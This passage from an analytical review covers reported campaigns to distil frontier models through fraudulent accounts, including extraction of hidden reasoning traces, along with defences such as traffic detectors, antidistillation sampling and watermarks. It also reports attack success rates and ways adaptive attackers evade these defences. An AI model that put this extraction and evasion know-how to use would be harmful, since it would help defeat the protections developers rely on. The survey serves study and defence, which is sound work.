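| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
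| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The evidence of copying therefore depends on patterns across accounts. Anthropic found that hundreds of coordinated accounts had sent very similar prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence", and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

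Some of this differed from the imitation described in earlier sections. DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's model could be trained this way without any text Claude had written. Other prompts asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its models to steer away from censored subjects. Moonshot later targeted Claude's reasoning traces.

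Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is consistent with collecting the best available training data, though any large customer might switch to a better model that quickly.

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but an outsider can check very little of it. The company gave totals and conclusions but no logs, and the one prompt it printed only approximates the real ones. It also left out the dates of the campaigns, so an outsider cannot compare the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's release history.

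The attribution may well be right, since metadata pointing to named employees is good evidence of who sent the prompts, but it is weaker evidence of why they sent them. Staff at an AI company also use coding assistants to write code, and one agentic coding task can take dozens of exchanges. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but does not say how many of the 13 million exchanges it could classify as different.

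### OpenAI's report on its hidden reasoning

OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated September 30, describes the company's next case, in which attackers tried to extract the full reasoning traces. OpenAI wrote that the operators had not broken its encryption or reached stored conversations.

Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the 16,000 prompts were attempts and that OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

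OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether the rest belonged to the same campaign. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link. When CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". Its report gives less support for its attribution than Anthropic's, which at least named the kinds of evidence behind each one.

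The evidence that the weakness existed is stronger. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, before the company had said anything in public. Their report makes it very likely that the traces could leak, but doesn't help identify who was collecting them.

### The US government's advisory

The government first made its accusations in general terms, in a memorandum (NSTM-4) that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on April 23, 2026. The American think tank CNAS (2026) quotes the memorandum's finding that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate campaigns on an industrial scale.

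In a joint advisory on distillation published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese AI companies and accused them of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. Five of the six accusations are as follows.

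| Company | Period | Models it allegedly improved | Skills it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1, V3 | legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Qwen | software engineering, customer-service dialogue, creating images and characters |
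| MiniMax | late 2025 | M2 | reasoning, software engineering, reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | coding, agentic functions |

The sixth is Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The agencies say it had collected billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 output by mid-2026. In October, Anthropic also alleged in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu had distilled the hacking and security skills of leading US models while developing its own.

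Some of the agencies' details can be checked, and the dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. DeepSeek allegedly copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 appeared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but then the period they gave is wrong. The error doesn't refute the accusation, though it does suggest that someone merged several lists without checking the dates.

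The Moonshot entry is odd for a different reason. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on, so training on that model's answers does not copy anything OpenAI had kept private.

The entries for these five companies list models and skills but do not explain how investigators connected the traffic to each company. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same data as the developers' reports. The agencies also judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but do not explain why.

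Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. The amount of data involved doesn't support this. Developers train a leading base model on trillions of tokens, and a few billion tokens of another model's answers are around a thousandth of that. But that would be plenty for fine-tuning, so the claim is more believable if it refers only to that stage.

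The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took. DeepSeek may not have paid much for such data. At $15 per million tokens, 150,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $22,500. The saving, which is much harder to estimate, would come from work that the American developers had already paid for.

### Replies and doubts

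DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025. Its researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model, like most, had picked up AI-generated text from the web. A model that sounds like ChatGPT may therefore have learned to do so from public web pages. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation in September, and its article included no reply.

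In July, US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers questioned the accusation for lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. The September advisory made a more precise claim, naming Claude Fable 5 as a source of "significant" data for Kimi K3, but the agencies did not publish the data behind it.

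*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the language-model research newsletter Interconnects, accepts that the exchanges took place but questions how much they explain. It calls the quantity of data a crude measure of its effect. Working another model's answers into a training pipeline is hard, and researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. The newsletter also considers the reported exchanges a small part of all the training data that developers generate through American APIs.

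The experiments described earlier support this caution, since 1,000 well-chosen traces improved a copy where a large set of ChatGPT conversations had not. Thirteen million exchanges could have helped a great deal or only a little, depending on what was in them. Measuring their effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies can do.

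The developers object to competitors distilling their models without permission, at scale and through accounts opened under false pretences. None of the accusers objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the agencies call it legitimate and useful. Academic researchers have openly trained copies on answers from Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5-Chat.

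They also have a stake in how the public interprets Chinese progress. Anthropic supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and argues that people wrongly see good Chinese models as evidence that the limits have failed, when those models depend "in significant part" on copied abilities. That might be true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for Anthropic, and the figures it published don't measure how much the models depend on copying.

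### How the scale compares with academic attacks

Most of the attacks in earlier sections used between a thousand and a few hundred thousand queries, and some of the reported campaigns were no bigger.

| Campaign or experiment | Target | Size |
|---|---|---|
| July campaign, two busiest days | OpenAI's models | 16,000 attempts |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 59,029 questions |
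| Birch and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | about 100,000 questions |
| DeepSeek, according to Anthropic | Claude | over 150,000 exchanges |
| Krishna and colleagues | BERT (MNLI) | 392,702 queries in the main experiment |
| Moonshot, according to Anthropic | Claude | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Wallace and colleagues | Google, Bing and Systran | about 4.5 million sentences each |
| MiniMax, according to Anthropic | Claude | over 13 million exchanges |

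DeepSeek's alleged total is about two and a half times what Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini for a research paper, but far below the 800,000 samples used to train DeepSeek's own smaller models. If Anthropic detected all of the traffic, Claude's answers were at most a modest part of DeepSeek's training data. They could still have been valuable, particularly Claude's grading.

MiniMax's campaign was about 220 times the size of the Gemini experiment, but the counts are only loosely comparable. A WMT14 sentence is a couple of dozen tokens long, while an exchange in an agentic coding session can be thousands of tokens long, so 3.4 million exchanges with Claude probably contain far more text than 4.5 million translated sentences.

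These campaigns also differ from academic attacks in purpose. Academic attackers usually copy one skill and stop when the copy matches the target on a test. A company improving a general model has no natural stopping point, because it can use answers on hundreds of subjects and would want new ones whenever the target improves, as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model suggests.

### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

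Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies all describe the campaigns as breaches of the developers' terms of use, though newspapers and officials often call them theft. Anyone who opens an account agrees to the provider's terms, and if a customer breaks them, the provider can close the account or sue for breach of contract. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and a company that trains on answers someone else collected may never have agreed to the terms.

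OpenAI tightened its rules on November 20. According to 日本時事新聞, the new usage policies forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to build a competing model, whether by writing training data and tasks, grading and ranking answers, or selecting data. This applies even if the customer is acting for somebody else or never trains a model. The policies also explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning, and require firms to get OpenAI's approval before reselling direct access to its models. OpenAI can enforce these rules more easily against intermediaries, who are its customers, than against the company they supply.

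Copyright law seems poorly suited to stopping this kind of copying. US law protects works with a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image whose applicant had named a machine as its only author. A developer would therefore struggle to claim copyright in text its model wrote. The developer also couldn't sue over duplicated weights, because a copy made by distillation doesn't contain them.

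A trade-secret claim has a stronger legal basis. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, allows lawsuits against people who obtain a secret by "improper means". It excludes reverse engineering from that category, which would help a company that bought access openly and studied the answers. But it includes misrepresentation, and fraudulent accounts might qualify. The developer must also have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Reasoning traces that the developer hides probably meet that test better than answers it sells to anyone.

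The White House memorandum and the agencies' advisory contain findings and advice but don't make distillation a crime. In November OpenAI backed both tighter export controls on chips and new legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract American models' abilities. Sanctions would avoid the problem with contracts because they would apply whatever the foreign company had agreed to. But they would depend much more on attribution, the part of these reports that outsiders can least verify.

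### What the developers changed, and what their figures count

In February Anthropic listed several responses: classifiers that look for distillation in its traffic, tools for spotting coordinated accounts, stricter identity checks for some kinds of customer, and the exchange of warning signs with other developers. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The agencies recommended something similar in September, advising developers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. (The next section covers published research on such methods.)

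On October 12, Anthropic announced what it called early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers "by around 90 to 99 percent". In a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic explains that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". So the percentage refers to reasoning traces and doesn't count ordinary answers, which make up most of what a customer receives. It also doesn't measure a change in the number of campaigns. 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure applies to extraction on Anthropic's own platform, while other companies' clouds also offer Claude.

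An estimate like this also covers only the extraction that Anthropic recognises, so a campaign that escaped detection both before and after would not affect it. A large cut in tokens also may not reduce what a copy learns by the same proportion. If a campaign had been collecting a million traces, a 99% reduction would leave it with 10,000, ten times the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used for training. However, an attacker with fewer traces has fewer good ones to choose from.

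Anthropic acknowledged that the new safeguards wrongly block some legitimate requests, though fewer than 0.1%, that some developers had to redesign their software, and that customers pay even for blocked requests. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to make biological weapons, and that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation.

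OpenAI followed on November 20 with results from its own tests, in which AI attackers tried to extract protected reasoning. The attackers changed their approach as they went and saw only what an ordinary customer would see. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
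|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are large improvements, but the test can't separate the effects of the newer model from those of the newer safeguards, because the two arrived together. As a rough illustration, 16,000 attempts like those of July would succeed 8,640 times at the first rate in the table and 32 times at the second, though real attackers may be better or worse than OpenAI's simulated ones. The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September, after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign, but the simulated attacks on its earlier reasoning still worked more than half the time.

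OpenAI also tested what an attacker loses by getting only summaries. It trained two copies of one starting model, one on an Astra-class model's full traces and the other on summaries. After some further reinforcement learning, the copy trained on full traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2%. When the copies could reason only briefly, the one trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Hiding the traces therefore seems to limit a copy mainly on problems that take long reasoning.

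OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that grew sharply over the summer. Its totals don't show whether that growth came from more copying or better detection. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate. Its new models also discard their earlier reasoning if a customer's program edits the conversation that produced it. Redoing the reasoning takes longer, costs the customer more and sometimes gives a worse answer.

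## Defences: detecting queries, altering answers and marking outputs

A company that sells access to a model can look for customers who seem to be copying it, make its answers less useful for training, or hide marks in the answers that will show up in a model trained on them. It can also return less information, as Google and OpenAI did after the logit attack. AI companies describe their countermeasures only in outline, so most of the evidence comes from academic experiments on small models.

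### Spotting nonsense queries

Krishna and colleagues, whose gibberish queries produced good copies of BERT models, also tested whether a service could detect such queries. They trained a classifier to tell the owner's real data from their WIKI queries, using the target's logits and last-layer vectors as input. When the classifier flags a query, the service returns a random answer, so the copy learns nothing from it. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

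| Task | WIKI queries | Random words | Real examples with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |
| SQuAD | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

WIKI queries were the only gibberish in the classifier's training data, but it also detected other kinds well. It doesn't protect against an attacker who sends ordinary news articles or reviews. It may also flag honest customers who write about unfamiliar subjects, because its examples of real text came from a single data set. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend it only for tasks where attackers can't easily collect real queries.

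They also tried a target model that could decline to answer, trained on a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions have no answer. It declined 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries. On questions that did have answers, the copy trained on WIKI queries scored 67.6 F1 and the copy trained on RANDOM queries scored 26.6, compared with 82.1 for the target. But the attacker can see which queries the target declined and adapt to this.

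### Why natural-looking queries are hard to flag

An attacker's question about a Wikipedia paragraph reads the same as a student's. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested two existing detectors of unusual text on individual queries. One detector rated an attacker's query as more suspicious than a normal one 49.5% of the time and the other did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

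Other detectors look for patterns across an account's queries. PRADA, from 2019, measures how far each query lies from the most similar earlier one. For honest users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, which artificial queries tend to distort. SEAT, from 2021, looks for accounts that send many pairs of similar queries. Both were built for image classifiers and transferred badly to text. With its original rules, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers, so both worked about as well as picking accounts at random.

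### Comparing a window of traffic with normal use

Liu and colleagues instead collect a window of queries, from one account or many, and ask whether the whole window resembles normal traffic. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which they use in squared form:

```
MMD² =   average similarity between two normal queries
       + average similarity between two queries in the window
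       − 2 × average similarity between a normal query and one in the window
```

If the window resembles normal traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For a small example, let two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 otherwise. (The figures are invented.)

| Topic | Normal traffic | Attacker's queries | Window with 10% from the attacker |
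|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Writing | 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Medicine | 20% | 80% | 26% |

Two normal queries share a topic with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. The probability is 0.66 for two of the attacker's queries and 0.24 for one normal query and one of the attacker's. For a window containing only the attacker's queries, MMD² is 0.38 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.24, or 0.56. A single query is not enough to identify the attacker, because honest customers ask about all three topics.

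In the mixed window, every difference from normal traffic shrinks to a tenth, so MMD² shrinks to a hundredth, or 0.0056. If the attacker sends only 5% of the queries, MMD² is 0.0014. Windows of normal traffic also differ a little by chance, so a value this small is easy to miss unless the window is large.

The real detector converts each query to a vector, and the similarity between two queries decreases gradually as their vectors get farther apart. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores they get from comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so they need no examples of attacks. They tested the detector on windows of 1,500 queries, using 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. They also adapted older methods to the same procedure, including Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a group of other points. The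 table gives the percentage of windows flagged.

| Detector | Normal windows | 5% attacker | 10% attacker | 25% attacker | All attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Detection depends heavily on window size. On five of the combinations, the detector caught 93.6% of windows with 10% attacker traffic when windows held 1,500 queries, but only 4.8% when they held 100. The normal traffic used for comparison also has to be clean. When attackers' queries made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows. In one test, attackers who chose their queries to evade the detector lowered detection at a 5% attacker share from 84% to 70%, but their copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%.

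The rate of false alarms would probably be higher in a real service, which has customers with narrow interests, because the honest windows came from the same pool of text as the reference traffic. In the example above, a hospital that sent 80% medical questions would score 0.56, the same as the attacker.

### What false alarms cost

When attackers are rare, most flagged accounts can be honest even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service checks one window from each of 100,000 accounts, and one account in a thousand belongs to an attacker. MMD catches all 100 attackers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it also flags about 300 honest customers, so only one in four flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. In a separate run of the detector, the false-alarm rate was 1.1%, which would reduce that share to one in twelve. SEAT's rate of 13.6% would reduce it to one in 137.

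A service that blocked every flagged account would therefore mostly block paying customers. It can instead have staff review the alarms, or respond in a way that does little harm when an alarm is false.

### Choosing tokens that are bad to learn from

A service that can't identify attackers can alter everyone's answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the target model picks each token of its reasoning trace. It favours tokens that are likely under the target model but would make a copy trained on them worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. The defender doesn't know which model will be trained as the copy, so the method uses a small proxy model in its place.

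In principle, they could train the proxy on each possible token and measure how much its error on the task rises. That would be far too slow, so they use a shortcut. They make a second version of the proxy, with its weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If this version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token moves a model in the bad direction. With P for the proxy and P′ for the worsened version, the method is:

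```
Δ(v) = ( ln P′(v) − ln P(v) ) / ε
new probability of token v  ∝  e^( ln T(v) / τ  +  λ Δ(v) )
```

Here ε is the size of the change to the proxy, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55, so the token that is worse for the copy is now the more likely one.

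In Savani and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter target could keep 70% accuracy while a copy trained on its traces performed worse than it had before training. Raising the target's sampling temperature enough to harm the copy equally cut the target's accuracy to 20%.

Accuracy scores don't reflect much of the harm to users, though. At a setting where the target scored 70.8%, one sample trace about a painter's sales repeated the word "fiber" and then stated that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other. The worked solution after the trace was correct, so a customer who reads only the answer loses little, but the trace is useless to anyone who wants to check the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that tests of such defences must cover the fluency and usability of traces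 as well as accuracy.

The protection also looks much weaker against an attacker who adapts. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained copies on the same altered traces with and without accounting for the defence. They also proposed Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation. The figures are percentages for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

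| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, ordinary training | Copy, adapted training | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling costs honest users five points of accuracy and makes them wait almost three times as long, but the adapted copy also loses only five points. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the defence's low and mild settings lost most of their effect once the copy was trained further.

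### Moving away from the proxy, or towards it

Product-of-Experts mixes the target's probabilities with those of the weaker proxy:

```
new probability of token v  ∝  T(v)^(1−γ) · P(v)^γ
```

The defence suppresses tokens to which the target gives a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that these tokens carry what a copy has not yet learned. A larger γ makes the target's answers more like the proxy's. An automatic judge rated the defence's traces as easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling.

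DOGe (short for defensive output generation) works in the opposite direction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain the target's last layer so that its reasoning differs as much as possible from what several proxies would write:

```
minimise   loss on correct text  −  λ × average KL( T‖Pᵢ ),   over the proxies Pᵢ
```

The second term applies only to tokens in the reasoning, so the final answer should stay accurate. The retraining happens once and doesn't slow the service down. Li and colleagues report that the retrained target did as well as before or better on its tasks, while copies of it did far worse than copies of the original model. They call the changes imperceptible to genuine users, but their illustration shows reasoning that is hard to follow. Their proof that copies will perform worse assumes most of what a defender would want proved, because it takes for granted that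 whatever is hard for the proxies to learn is hard for other models too.

One method moves the target towards a proxy and the other moves it away, yet both made copies worse in their own tests. So nobody yet seems to know what makes a trace useful for training a copy.

A service can also generate the trace normally and edit it afterwards. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Another language model can rewrite the trace according to instructions, or the service can use gradients to search for the changes that most harm a copy. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can badly reduce the quality of the traces. All these methods matter less for services that already hide their traces, because those services can alter only summaries and answers.

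### Paraphrases, wrong answers and missing steps

*DistillGuard* tested nine simpler defences against an attacker who did not try to adapt. The table gives the copy's scores, in per cent, under the strongest setting of each type of defence. The last column gives the relative drop in the target's own score on mathematics problems.

| Defence | Copy, mathematics | Copy, programming | Target's loss in mathematics |
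|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8% |
| 30% of answers replaced by wrong ones | 66.6 | 93.9 | 24% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 84% |

Paraphrasing made answers slightly worse for customers and did not affect the copy. Wrong answers lowered the copy's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but did very little harm to its mathematics. This fits the findings of Muennighoff and colleagues, who successfully trained a model on reasoning traces of which barely half were correct.

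Only removing the working had a large effect, and the results may exaggerate its benefit. The target's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although it had already solved the problems before the filter deleted the working. That score should hardly have changed if the final answers were left intact, so perhaps the filter often deleted or damaged them too. If so, the copy's score may have dropped to 31.4% partly because it was trained on bad answers.

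### Sharing randomness between accounts

The method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* leaves the target's probabilities alone and controls the random numbers that it uses to draw tokens. The service sorts queries into groups by meaning. It then derives the random numbers for each answer from the group and from how many queries the account has sent in that group:

```
random seed = secret function of ( group of the query, account's query count in that group )
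```

When two accounts each ask their first question about adding fractions, both get the same random numbers, so similarly worded questions will probably get nearly the same answers. An account that asks again gets new random numbers, so a customer with a single account sees answers with exactly the usual probabilities.

The method reduces the number of independent answers an attacker can collect through many accounts. In the simplest case, where the answers don't depend on the query, 50 accounts with 400 queries each would collect only 400 different answers instead of 20,000. The usual bound on a copy's error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it would be about seven times as large with 400 answers as with 20,000. With real queries, the bound depends on how many groups the queries fall into, and the method helps only if there are far fewer groups than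 accounts.

The copies in the table learned from answers by a large Qwen model. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Copy | Before training | Ordinary answers | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
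| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The copies still made between 56% and 81% of their usual gains, even though the set-up suited the defence. The queries were ten wordings of each question, so the shared randomness had many near-duplicates to act on. Anthropic described accounts that sent very similar prompts in large numbers, but an attacker with more varied questions would probably lose less. The defence would also give less varied answers to honest organisations that use many accounts, such as research groups running large evaluations.

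### A honeypot of useless facts

Dai and Dong designed their defence for attackers who base follow-up questions on the target's answers, as their version of QEDKS does. For each field, they collected 1,500 facts that are true but useless for the tasks an attacker cares about, such as facts about obsolete medical theories. They linked each fact to three others. When a customer's behaviour looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its answer. If the customer asks about that topic, the reply mentions more of them.

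The attacker's method picks these obscure topics because the copy's perplexity on them is high. In a run of 200 queries, over 90% of those sent after detection went to the honeypot. With 500 queries to GPT-4.1, the defence cut the copy's agreement with the target on medical exam questions from 62.3% to 54.1%. Over five tests in medicine, finance and law, agreement fell by 6.2 points on average. The defence had almost no effect on attackers who use a fixed list of questions. In the hardest case Dai and Dong tried, an attacker who adapted to the defence lost only about one point.

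The suspicion score depends on the length of a query, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how long the session has lasted. None of 8,242 exam questions triggered the defence, but separate questions aren't a good test because the score rises as a session goes on. For heavy but honest users, the 95th percentile of the score reached 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.60. A false alarm would do little harm, since the customer would only see an irrelevant but true remark at the end of each answer.

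### Proving that a copy exists

Providers that can't stop people copying their models may still want evidence of copying. Krishna and colleagues had the target model give wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries, and recorded those queries and answers. The wrong answers serve as marks because a copy trained on them tends to memorise them. On MNLI, a copy gave the recorded wrong answer to 52.8% of the marked queries after ordinary training and 87.2% after longer training, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained without marks. The marks lowered the copy's accuracy on normal questions by only half a point, so they did not prevent copying.

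To test a suspect model, the owner sends it n marked queries and counts the recorded wrong answers, m. If an unrelated model would give such an answer with probability q, its chance of giving at least m of them is:

```
p = Σ C(n,k) q^k (1 − q)^(n−k),   summed over k = m ... n
```

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. With ten queries and q = 0.028, an unrelated model would give five or more of the wrong answers about four times in a million, so five matches out of ten would be strong evidence if q is right.

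The owner can run this test only on a model that the public can query, so the test cannot detect a copy kept for private use. An attacker who expects such marks can weaken them. The marking also gives honest users a deliberately wrong answer to one query in a thousand, which a medical or legal service could hardly accept.

### Marks that survive training

A signal used to trace copying can be subtler than a wrong answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes GINSEW, a 2023 method that adds a secret wave-shaped signal to the target model's token sampling. The owner then looks for the same signal in a suspect model.

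Text watermarks were originally meant to show that a machine had written a passage. A common type uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the target model slightly favour one half, the "green" tokens. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that such watermarks are "radioactive", meaning that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a faint form of the watermark. They could detect it even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked.

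The test counts green tokens in text that the suspect model writes. An unrelated model should pick green tokens about half the time. If g of n tokens are green, the usual measure of the excess is:

```
z = ( g − n/2 ) / √( n/4 )
```

Suppose 52% of the tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, z is 1.3, which often happens by chance. In 10,000 tokens, z is 4, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 30,000 tests. A very weak trace can therefore become convincing evidence if the owner can collect enough text. The calculation holds only if the tokens are independent, so a repeated phrase should count only once.

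### False ownership claims

A positive watermark test shows that a model learned from marked text, but not how the developer got the text. The developer may have picked it up from public web pages, as DeepSeek said of the AI-generated text in its base model's training data. The owner would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the text came instead from querying the API through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

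Honest statistical mistakes can also lead to false accusations. If an owner ran 100,000 tests, with various keys on various models, about three unrelated models would pass the one-in-30,000 threshold by chance. The value of q, the rate at which unrelated models give the recorded answers, matters even more. Many models make some of the same mistakes. If q were 20% instead of 2.8%, five matches out of ten would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

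A dishonest owner could fake evidence of copying. Only the owner keeps the list of marked queries, so they could write it after seeing the suspect model's mistakes, producing a perfect match that proves nothing. To guard against this, a court or an outside expert could require that the owner had deposited the marks and the test procedure with a third party before the suspect model appeared, and could run the same test on models known to be unrelated.

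## Measuring a copy and comparing attacks

An owner who suspects copying has to show that two models are too similar to be independent, while a researcher testing an attack has to measure how much of the copy's behaviour came from the target. Researchers measure this in different ways and on different models and tasks, so success rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Agreement between two good models

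Two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right can agree on from 80 to 100 of them, depending on how many mistakes they share.

| Mistakes | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in common | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| In common only by chance | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% |
| All in common | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

For a two-class task and accuracies a and b that add up to at least 1, the limits are:

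```
a + b − 1   ≤   agreement   ≤   1 − |a − b|
```

High accuracy therefore can't show that a copy follows its target closely. A fidelity of 82% isn't evidence of copying here either, because two unrelated models would agree that often by chance.

Researchers also name these measures inconsistently. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues found five other names for fidelity, including "extraction accuracy", which is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, accuracy extraction means matching the target on ordinary inputs, and fidelity extraction means matching it even on adversarial ones. Both would count as fidelity under the definitions used so far.

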